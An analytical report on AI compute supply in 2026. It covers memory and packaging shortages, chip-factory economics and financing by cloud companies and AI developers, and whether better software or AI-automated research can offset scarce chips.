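If a company moves 10 of every 100 wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, it loses a tenth of its ordinary memory and gains only a third of that amount in HBM, so its total output falls by almost 7%. Growth in HBM therefore makes memory scarcer overall. AI servers also need ordinary DRAM, and a Rubin server has three times as much per central processor as a Blackwell server.

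Weak sales of phones and PCs add less to the supply of HBM than the amount of memory they free would suggest. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free 7% of the world's DRAM, equal in bits to nearly 80% of the HBM that customers want in 2026. But a wafer yields three times as many bits of ordinary DRAM as of HBM, so the freed wafers would yield only about a quarter more HBM. They expect a smaller fall in shipments, of 10 to 15%.

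Nvidia is considering memory stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for Rubin Ultra, a later version of Rubin, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026). Each GPU would have a third less memory, so the same supply of DRAM dies would equip 50% more GPUs. The cost per bit would be 10 to 20% higher, because every stack needs a base die regardless of how many layers it has.

Memory has become so expensive that spending is now a poor guide to chip output. HBM already made up 60% of what the four designers' chips cost to make in 2025. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) expects the largest cloud companies to raise their investment by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory of all kinds taking 47% and then 68% of the total. If they invested 100 in 2025, the forecast works out as follows:

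| | Total | Memory | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 198 | 93 | 105 |
| 2027 | 297 | 202 | 95 |

Spending on everything except memory, including processors and buildings, would fall by about a tenth in 2027, even as total spending rose by half. The forecast may well exaggerate memory's share, but some of the record investment is clearly going toward higher prices.

### The shortages at the end of 2026

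Chiam and colleagues described packaging in March as tight but easing, and said that TSMC had little reason to build packaging lines for wafers it could not make. In September, however, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that packaging was still in short supply, as were TSMC's two newest nodes. Analysts had also cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from 4 million TPUs to 3 million, reportedly because of limited CoWoS packaging. Packaging may have eased for the industry as a whole but not for every customer.

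TSMC's forecasts have become less hopeful during the year. In April C.C. Wei expected supply to meet demand in 2027. In June he told reporters that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). By October he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow. At a ceremony in Arizona in early December he told customers that he had no more wafers to share, Mint reports.

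Wei joked at the same event that the customers should blame ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, whose managers were in the audience, for delivering too few machines. The Taiwanese news site UDN reports that a lack of memory and power-management chips is delaying the machine makers, though it names no source. If so, the chip shortage is slowing the expansion of chip production that should end it. Wei's joke is weak evidence, and he gains from pressing his suppliers. It still gives some support to Patel's forecast that machines will become the limit, because TSMC's finance chief had seen no bottleneck in machines in July.

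Power could also become the limit again. The Russian site ServerNews reports that TSMC has sent staff to check whether American data centres are actually being built and will have electricity. It also cites a June report that construction had started on only half of the data centres due to open in 2026.

Memory prices are still rising, but more slowly. TrendForce figures reported by ITHome show DRAM contract prices rising about 80% in the second quarter of 2026, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives TrendForce's fourth-quarter forecast for ordinary DRAM as 10 to 15%. Either way, prices at the end of the year are close to three times their first-quarter level.

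DRAM prices can rise more slowly while the shortage continues, because some long-term contracts now have price ceilings and makers of phones and PCs cannot afford to pay much more. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect the leading makers to supply 30 to 50% less DRAM over the next two to three quarters. That figure probably refers to the DRAM left for buyers without long-term contracts, since TrendForce expects total output to keep growing through 2028.

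TrendForce forecasts that DRAM price rises will shrink during 2027, to at most 5% a quarter in the second half, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Prices start to fall in early 2028 in its main scenario and in late 2027 in its pessimistic one (UDN, 2026). SK Hynix's chief executive has said that the shortage could last until 2030, but memory makers benefit when customers believe that and sign long contracts, so TrendForce's forecast deserves somewhat more weight.

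### Which forecast fits, and what would settle it

So far, supply shortages seem to have delayed the growth of AI computing power rather than capped it. TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity in 2025, and it has greatly increased 3-nanometre output during the worst shortage of those wafers. Computing power has kept growing at about 2.5 times a year throughout. But part of that growth came from AI companies taking wafers and memory from phones and PCs, and by the end of 2027 they will have taken most of what they can. Patel expects EUV machines to become the limit in 2028 or 2029, so fast growth up to 2026 does not refute his forecast.

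Sales in 2027 and 2028 will be a much better test. If quarterly sales grew 2.5 times in the year to the third quarter of 2026, they reached about 10 million H100-equivalents in that quarter. The table shows the results of different growth rates.

| Growth per year | Third quarter of 2027 | Third quarter of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 25 million | 63 million |
| 2 times | 20 million | 40 million |
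| 1.4 times | 14 million | 20 million |

About 60 million in late 2028 would be strong evidence against a cap in this decade, because AI companies would have reached it even with little left to take from phones. If computing power per packaging wafer keeps rising as it did in 2025, about 20 million would mean that nearly all the growth came from better chips and that chipmakers were using hardly any more silicon for AI than in 2026.

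Weak sales in 2027 would reveal little about the cause on their own, because TSMC's new 3-nanometre fabs are due to start volume production at different times in 2027 and 2028 and will need time to reach full output. If sales sped up after that, the shortage would have been temporary. Patel would be right about the cause if sales stayed low while finished cleanrooms still lacked machines. Comparing ASML's deliveries with its plans would help to show whether machines were in short supply.

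Low chip sales would be evidence of a supply cap only if prices stayed high. If memory and GPU rental prices fell too, as they might in TrendForce's pessimistic scenario, it would be more likely that customers wanted fewer chips or had nowhere with enough power to install them.

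## Whether investors will pay for enough factories

A chip factory started now will reach full production between 2029 and 2031, so building one is a bet on demand in the 2030s. The leading chipmakers have enough cash to make that bet, but they hesitate because they do not know how long their customers will keep buying. The largest customers now spend money about as fast as their businesses bring it in.

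### Why only three companies still compete

A leading-edge fab cost about $1 billion in the mid-1990s. IBS estimates that a 2-nanometre fab costs $28 billion, so the cost has doubled roughly every six years. In the early 2000s, more than 20 companies made the most advanced chips. Most of them dropped out over the following generations, because each new process cost more to develop and they had too few customers to spread the cost over. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, gave up its 7-nanometre process in 2018, which left only TSMC, Samsung and Intel making the most advanced chips.

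TSMC's quarterly results and forecasts add up to revenue of about $176 billion for 2026, and it plans to invest about 35% of that. A rival a tenth of its size that invested the same share would have about $6 billion a year, so a single fab would use up more than four years of its investment budget. To pay for fabs, Samsung can also draw on its memory profits, and Intel on sales of its own processors and on government support.

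### What an empty fab costs

A chipmaker pays for a fab at the start and then counts the cost against its profits over several years, which accountants call depreciation. An analyst cited in techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) expects TSMC's 3-nanometre equipment, in use since 2022, to be fully depreciated by 2027, which implies a period of about five years. IBS's $28 billion fab makes 50,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 a year. If its owner writes off the whole cost in five years, then

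$28 billion ÷ (5 × 600,000) ≈ $9,300 per wafer.

The yearly charge stays the same when orders fall, so each remaining wafer has to carry more of it.

| Share of capacity in use | Depreciation per wafer |
|---|---|
| 100% | $9,300 |
| 80% | $11,700 |
| 60% | $15,600 |
| 40% | $23,300 |

Epoch AI uses a price of $20,000 a wafer for 3-nanometre work. At that price, the fab would have to run at 47% of capacity to cover depreciation, before paying for staff, chemicals or electricity. If a glut pushed the price down to $15,000, the fab would have to run at 62%.

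The table somewhat exaggerates the danger, because buildings last longer than five years and TSMC can convert some equipment to newer processes. A fab also keeps working after its owner has fully depreciated it, and TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that margins are then generally very high. But much of the profit from a fab planned today would therefore come after 2034, so investors would have to rely on a forecast of AI demand many years ahead.

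### Who pays for caution

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argues that TSMC has protected itself by passing the risk to its customers. Its capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, while cloud companies were rapidly increasing theirs. If TSMC builds too little, its fabs stay full and profitable, but companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google lose sales because they cannot serve everyone who wants to use AI. Thompson thinks these companies underrate this loss because it is hard to see and will not bankrupt them.

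TSMC has much less money at stake in the supply of wafers than its customers do. At Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt and a price of $20,000 a wafer, TSMC earns about $1.1 billion from the 3-nanometre wafers in a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $50 billion. A fab making 600,000 of these wafers a year would bring in $12 billion, and its customers would need those wafers to fill about $550 billion worth of data centres.

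Lost sales overstate the harm, though, because a cloud company that cannot get chips also avoids the cost of the data centre. It loses only the profit, which is much harder to estimate. TSMC's caution also looks more reasonable given what it knew at the time, since its 3-nanometre lines still had spare capacity in early 2025.

Thompson proposes more competition. If TSMC feared losing orders to Samsung or Intel, it would build more fabs, and its rivals' fabs would add to the supply. But a chip designer needs years to get a chip working on another company's process and may end up with a worse product, so no customer wants to go first.

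TSMC has become bolder since Thompson wrote this in January. Wei said in July that he always considers the competition when planning capacity, and in October, according to Zhang, that TSMC did not want to leave business to others. TSMC is also discussing using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build, on condition that TSMC runs the plant. That would let a customer pay part of the construction cost. Competition may be having the effect Thompson hoped for, but the surge in orders alone could explain the change.

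### What past gluts taught chipmakers

Memory makers have the strongest reasons to be cautious about building factories. One company's ordinary memory chips can usually replace another's, so prices depend heavily on total supply. When prices rise, all the makers build at once, and their new factories start production two or three years later. If demand has weakened by then, prices collapse. The makers keep producing because the factories are already paid for and any price above the running costs is better than nothing.

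Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 after one such glut, and Japan's Elpida in 2012. In 2023, after the pandemic boom in electronics ended, Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won ($11 billion), and Micron lost $5.8 billion. Three years later Micron made an adjusted profit of $86.8 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). That swing gives Micron good reason to doubt that today's prices will last.

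Bateman (2026), an analyst at the research firm Omdia, goes further and argues that memory makers have engineered the scarcity and are in no hurry to end it. They do profit from it. In its latest quarter, Micron kept 87 cents of each dollar of sales after direct production costs. But any severe shortage would produce high profits, whether or not the makers had planned it.

The history of memory chips is a weaker guide to TSMC, whose customers cannot easily switch to another supplier. TSMC's main risk is that its customers are too optimistic. If three AI companies each expect to win half the market, together they will order enough chips for 150% of it. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". This is one reason TSMC sends staff to check on data centres.

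### What the suppliers plan to spend

TSMC's plans in the table come from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) and Zhang's transcript of the October call. ASML's plans come from Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026) and cash.ch's *KI-Boom treibt Chipausrüster ASML an*. Micron's plans come from Asianet Newsable.

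| Company | Latest plan | When it adds supply |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $60–64 billion in 2026, and far more in 2026–28 than in the previous three years | 2-nanometre capacity more than doubles in 2027; new 3-nanometre fabs start in 2027 and 2028 |
| ASML | 30% more capacity in 2027, and possibly another 30% or more in 2028 | First phase of a second Dutch site due in 2029 |
| Micron | $27.4 billion in fiscal 2026, then about $25 billion in the next half-year alone | Much of the increase is for cleanrooms that open from late 2028 |

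TSMC has not published a budget for 2027. Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, both above the average forecast of $75 billion. Wei called demand for advanced chips extremely strong. His remark that TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027, which onvista's *TSMC trotz Rekordgewinn mit verhaltenem Ausblick* (2026) contrasts with ASML's optimism, referred to weak demand for consumer electronics. Park (2026) reports on the Korean news site iNews24 that TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only about 4 to 9% a year, and most future growth will go to advanced processes.

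Neither TSMC nor Micron is short of money. TSMC's operations brought in about NT$920 billion in the third quarter, more than twice what it invested, and it held $126 billion in cash and securities. Micron's operations brought in $44 billion in its latest quarter, and it invested about 25% of that. According to Wallstreetcn, Micron intends to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time, mainly by buying back shares.

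A company that expects a shortage beyond 2028 and has cash to spare would normally build more. Micron's chief operating officer, Manish Bhatia, says in The Standard's *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells* (2026) that new capacity can come online "only so fast". Fear of another glut would also hold back building, and Micron's figures do not show which reason matters more. Micron could afford to build more, so it is limited by time or by its willingness to build.

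### How the buyers pay

Suppliers' profits come largely from a few cloud companies. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Meta and Oracle had grown by about 70% a year since the second quarter of 2023. Their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment, had grown by about 23% a year. If those trends continued, spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

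The date varies widely between companies. Oracle had already passed that point, and Amazon was reaching it in June. If the trends continued, Alphabet would reach it in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. Epoch AI describes these dates as simple extrapolations, which don't account for the possibility that AI investments will make cash flow grow faster.

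All five companies remain profitable, and passing that point would not in itself cause a loss, because they spread the cost of a data centre over its life, as TSMC does with a fab. But they would then have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding, and the gap between spending and cash flow would widen quickly. Analysts expected about $730 billion of AI capital spending in 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). If spending and cash flow both started at that level and followed their trends, a year later spending would be $1,240 billion and cash flow $900 billion. The companies would have to find the other $340 billion elsewhere that year.

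Investors have already started paying for factories. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. FactSet (2026) also reports large leasing deals.

AI developers depend even more on outside funding, and they often have to buy computing capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing strongly or investors cover the difference.

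Lenders have taken on part of that risk. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $15 billion of the debt pays for data centres, and the other $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A separate company buys the TPUs, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money by selling the equipment, and Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

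Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom guarantees and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not. The unguaranteed debt also comes due later, which accounts for part of the difference. Still, some investors were willing to rely on Anthropic and its equipment alone.

Epoch AI concluded in August that finance is not the immediate obstacle. That conclusion rests on these deals, and larger ones will test it. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW in this way by the end of 2028, which would take up to $700 billion at the price of the first deal. The guarantees also concentrate risk, because if AI revenue fell short of expectations, Broadcom would lose chip sales and have to pay its customers' debts at the same time.

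### Deposits and long contracts

Customers can make chipmakers less cautious by accepting some of the risk. Under a "take-or-pay" contract, a customer pays for an agreed quantity even if it no longer wants the chips. If customers had reserved all of the $28 billion fab's output this way but used only 60%, they would still have to pay for the idle 40%, which carries about $2.2 billion of depreciation a year. That is a small price for insurance compared with $730 billion of AI spending.

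Micron has signed 26 take-or-pay agreements, some of which run until 2031. They cover about $150 billion of future revenue, and customers have backed them with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits (Rooprai, 2026, *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*). The $32 billion exceeds Micron's capital spending for all of fiscal 2026. Micron says the agreements gave it the confidence to build more cleanrooms. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that chipmakers were speeding up their plans because of such commitments from customers.

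Contracts protect chipmakers only as long as customers can pay. $150 billion is about seven months of revenue for Micron at the sales it forecasts for the current quarter, whereas a new fab has to earn money for many years. Deposits are safer because the chipmaker already has the cash. TSMC doesn't finance its customers or their customers, so if an AI company failed, TSMC would lose orders but not money it had lent.

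### How to tell whether money is the limit

Some people in the industry think money is already the limit. The Information calls capital, rather than compute, the main bottleneck in its introduction to a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies are "neoclouds", which specialise in renting out AI chips and have much less cash than Google or Microsoft. According to onvista, the consultancy Gartner expects 80% of neoclouds to fail or be taken over in the coming years and sees a risk of write-downs on projects worth $3.5 trillion.

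Financial trouble at neoclouds alone would not reduce chip output as long as richer companies are waiting to buy the chips that neoclouds cannot afford. A lack of money would limit total output only if demand fell across buyers as a whole.

A shortage of money would show most clearly at ASML, because chipmakers would postpone their orders and leave it with machines it could not sell. But some customers want to order for 2029 and 2030, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026), and ASML still expects supply to fall short of demand. This suggests that the limit is machines and time rather than money.

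Loan terms could give an earlier warning. Rising interest rates already worry investors. If lenders demanded much more than 8.5% on debt without a guarantee, or refused to lend without one, AI developers would have to slow down even if chips were available. Customers might also stop paying deposits, or cloud companies might cut their budgets while chips sat unsold.

Investment in computing infrastructure is growing so fast that funding is more likely to become a limit later in the decade. This investment reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If it grew by 70% a year for three more years while the economy grew by 5% a year, it would reach about 6% of GDP. Investors might pay for that if AI were earning enough, but they would be risking far more money than they have so far.

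A loss of confidence would affect chip sales sooner than chip capacity. Chipmakers would notice quickly if their biggest customers cut spending, as the market analyst Zavier Wong says in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Fabs already under construction would probably still open, perhaps with fewer machines. The larger effect on capacity would come around 2030 or later, when fabs that chipmakers had decided in 2027 not to build would otherwise have reached full production.

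## Whether better software can make up for scarce chips

A new fab takes years to build, but an AI company can install better software on its existing chips within days. Better software has recently cut the computing needed for a given result several-fold each year, faster than the supply of chips has grown. If that continued, AI could do far more even with a fixed number of chips. But finding better software may take a growing number of chips.

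### How the same chips do more

A company can train a model with less compute by improving the model's design, training data or training procedure. Researchers multiply this gain by the physical compute to get "effective compute". If methods become three times as efficient while a company's stock of chips doubles, its effective compute grows sixfold.

Much of the gain seems to come from data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article by Anson Ho. Developers filter out poor text and train on material that suits the tasks they care about. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 40% fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and took 3% of the compute. Distillation may also have helped developers with fewer chips,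 such as China's DeepSeek, catch up. But someone has to train the larger model first, so distillation helps the leading company much less.

Small models are also cheaper to run, because a model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Companies reduce the cost further in several ways:

- **Lower precision.** A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes if each is a 16-bit number and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller version fits on one H100 and loses some accuracy.
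- **Batching.** An H100 needs about 10 milliseconds to read 35 gigabytes from its memory, so it can make about 100 passes through the model each second. With one user, that produces 100 tokens a second. With 40 users sharing each pass, it produces nearly 4,000. As Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains, operators get the most from a GPU by serving many requests at once. Very large batches make each user wait longer.
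- **Speculative decoding.** A small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If it guesses four and each has an 80% chance of being right, a pass yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens on average instead of one.

These gains do not simply multiply. For example, speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, and a large batch leaves less of that capacity idle. Operators can also split the work between different chips, since reading a prompt mostly takes arithmetic and writing the answer mostly takes memory bandwidth.

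### How fast software improves

The first two rows of the table come from Ho's article. The catch-up figure is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI. The range for prices is from Epoch AI, and the estimate of software's part in them is from a 2025 study quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

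| What becomes cheaper | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (the first stage of training), 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times |
| All training, recent years | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |
| Training a model to match an existing one, 2023–2025 | no single figure | 16 to 60 times |
| Running a model of fixed ability, by price | no single figure | 9 to 900 times |
| Running a model of fixed ability, software only | about 3 times | no figure |

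The fastest rates are poor guides to how far software can replace chips. Prices fall partly because hardware gets cheaper and sellers compete, and the 2025 study tried to remove both effects to reach its figure of 3. Matching an existing model is also easier than building a better one, since the methods are already known. Ho's figure of 10 is a best guess, and he calls the evidence for such estimates shoddy, partly because companies rarely publish how much compute they use.

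Europe 2031 forecasts that total AI compute will be growing only 1.25-fold a year by 2031. Even if software improved just threefold a year, the amount of work those chips could do at today's quality would still grow about 3.8-fold a year (1.25 × 3).

That calculation assumes that software would improve as quickly if chip supply slowed, which is doubtful for training. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from models one at a time and measured the loss in efficiency. These innovations, together with others taken from other studies, explained less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

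Much of the rest came from innovations that help more as training runs grow. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Part of the apparent gain from better software therefore comes from using more chips, and that part would stop if training runs stopped growing. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers extrapolated from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to 10^23. Ho also points out that models improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little. He thinks better data explains this.

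### Why capacity for agents grew faster than raw compute

Jason Li estimates that agent capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. Li compared all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with those sold up to a year earlier. All of the growth came from hardware rather than better software, because the Epoch AI index that Li used leaves software out. Agent capacity per unit of arithmetic grew about 1.8 times (4.6 divided by 2.6) because of better memory and connections, and support for lower precision.

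Memory matters so much because agents work with long records of what they have read and done. The index is calculated for agents that each have 262,000 tokens of context already stored and add about 1,000 more per request, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Longer contexts take up more memory, so fewer users fit in each batch. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) also finds that the balance of arithmetic, memory size and memory speed that an agent needs varies widely with its task.

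Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the agent capacity but only 50% of the arithmetic. By Epoch AI's model, one GB300, a late Blackwell, can serve eight times as many agents as an H200, the last of the Hopper family. Rubin should bring a smaller gain, about 2.2 times, so Epoch AI expects growth to slow. There is already some sign of this in the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026, which added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock.

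The 4.6 estimate has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, which covers only uncertainty about which chips companies sold. Real performance can differ much more. When Epoch AI checked its model against the language model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. In AgentPerf, a test reported by Forkast, a GB300 system ran about 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an H200, a larger gap between chip generations than the index shows. AgentPerf measures working systems, so its results also depend on how well engineers have tuned the software for each chip.

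The index does not include software gains. If the threefold yearly gain also applied to agents, the world's chips could run about 14 times (4.6 × 3) as many agents of the same ability as a year earlier.

### Why efficiency can raise demand for chips

Cheaper AI leads people to use more of it. If software makes each task e times cheaper and the price falls equally, the number of chips that customers want changes by a factor of

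e^(η − 1),

where η is the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly use responds to price. Suppose tasks become 10 times cheaper. If η is 1.5, people buy about 32 times as many tasks and need 3.2 times as many chips. If η is 0.5, they buy only 3.2 times as many tasks and need about a third of the chips. The first case is known as the Jevons paradox, after a 19th-century economist who saw that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal.

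AI has so far looked like the first case. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in early 2024 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, about 330 times as many, according to company figures in Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence* (2026). The monthly total grew nearly sevenfold in the last year of that period. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that the five largest cloud companies spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier.

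These figures do not show that lower prices caused the growth. Models also became able to do new kinds of work, some of which customers would have paid for at the old prices. The new work takes far more tokens. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps, and an agent may take 20 to 100 turns to finish one task, according to a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. Token counts also exaggerate the growth in computing, because an agent can reread stored text with little computation.

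When chipmakers cannot supply more chips, better software makes each existing chip more valuable. This helps explain why rents for old Hopper chips rose in 2026 while software kept improving. Better software therefore lets AI do more work during a shortage, but it probably does not end the shortage.

### Whether research on algorithms needs more chips

AI companies hope that AI will soon do most of the research that makes software better. Millions of AI researchers could then look for improvements at once. They would still have to test their ideas by training models, and each test occupies chips. How far extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Economists often describe it with this production function:

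Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is the pace of progress, K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and α is the weight on compute. Suppose that the weights are equal, so α = 0.5, and that K, L and Y all start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L).

If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, 0.5/L approaches 0 and Y approaches 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so unlimited researchers would only double the pace of progress. The table gives the results for other elasticities, also with compute fixed.

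| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 270 | no limit |

An elasticity of 1 or more removes the limit that chips impose, but progress could still slow as the easy ideas run out.

Compute probably has more than half the weight in how fast AI research progresses, and researchers have the rest. In an interview quoted in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, a researcher on Google's Gemini models guessed that the programme would go "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". That implies 1% more compute speeds up progress by about 0.7%. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reached almost the same figure, 0.67, from the share of research money that goes to compute, in *The software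 intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). With that weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between compute and researchers, unlimited researchers using the same compute would make progress only 1.5 times as fast. With an elasticity of 1, ten times the researchers would make it about 2.2 times as fast.

AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. Inference Magazine argues that a company short of compute for experiments should not run these systems unless their ideas are better than those of its best people.

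More chips would not remove every limit either. People may have to keep doing some of the research. A formula in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) implies that if AI could do 90% of research tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, unlimited compute would raise research capacity to at most 100 times that of the human researchers alone (1 ÷ 0.1²). In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell adds that millions of AI researchers would have to divide up their work and recombine the results, which may cap progress even after AI does all the research.

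### What company data show about the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They collected data on staff, wages, compute and GPU rental costs for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. They assume that companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs. If wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute and a company responds by using about 26% more compute per employee, the elasticity σ is about 2.6.

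Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. The first uses raw compute as the input and estimates an elasticity of 2.58, which means researchers could easily replace chips. The second instead uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Its estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically no different from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

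The versions give different results because compute became cheaper by one measure and more expensive by the other. The price of an operation fell steeply compared with wages, and companies bought far more operations per employee, as they would if compute could replace labour. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of a single experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for such experiments anyway, which suggests that they could not do without them.

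Both estimates are fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. They also had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Using the wrong fraction would not matter if the true one stayed constant, but for the second estimate this assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, which may push the estimate towards zero. The study is more useful for showing that the answer depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones than for its numbers.

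### The case that chips will not hold back research

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), accepts that estimates from the rest of the economy would cap the speed-up in AI progress at between 2 and 100 times. Those estimates put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.45 to 0.87. He doubts that they apply to AI research. Most come from industries such as manufacturing, where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best.

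Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that these still need nearly as much computing power as the models themselves. Davidson replies that progress did not slow over the past ten years, even though companies could run fewer and fewer of these large experiments because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips.

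This reply is weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right. The largest training runs were growing throughout those years, and that growth may have produced much of the measured progress. We can't tell from the record how fast software would improve if training runs stayed the same size.

Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, at which chips would limit research only after a large speed-up. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. Ho, who expects chips to be a strong bottleneck, gives about 15% to a similar outcome. They disagree more about the mechanism than about the odds, and both think such rapid growth is less likely than not.

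### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

AI now does a substantial part of the research work at leading companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of OpenAI's research compute spent on running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. It also cites Anthropic, whose researchers said in April that AI made them about four times as productive, and whose engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter as in 2024. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was still doubling about every month.

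OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments, so it evidently thinks AI labour is worth some of them. But a share can grow 100-fold only if it starts at 1% or less, and the company may still use most of its research compute for experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether AI already improves itself fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. By their estimate, each extra point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, the gain per point was

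4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%.

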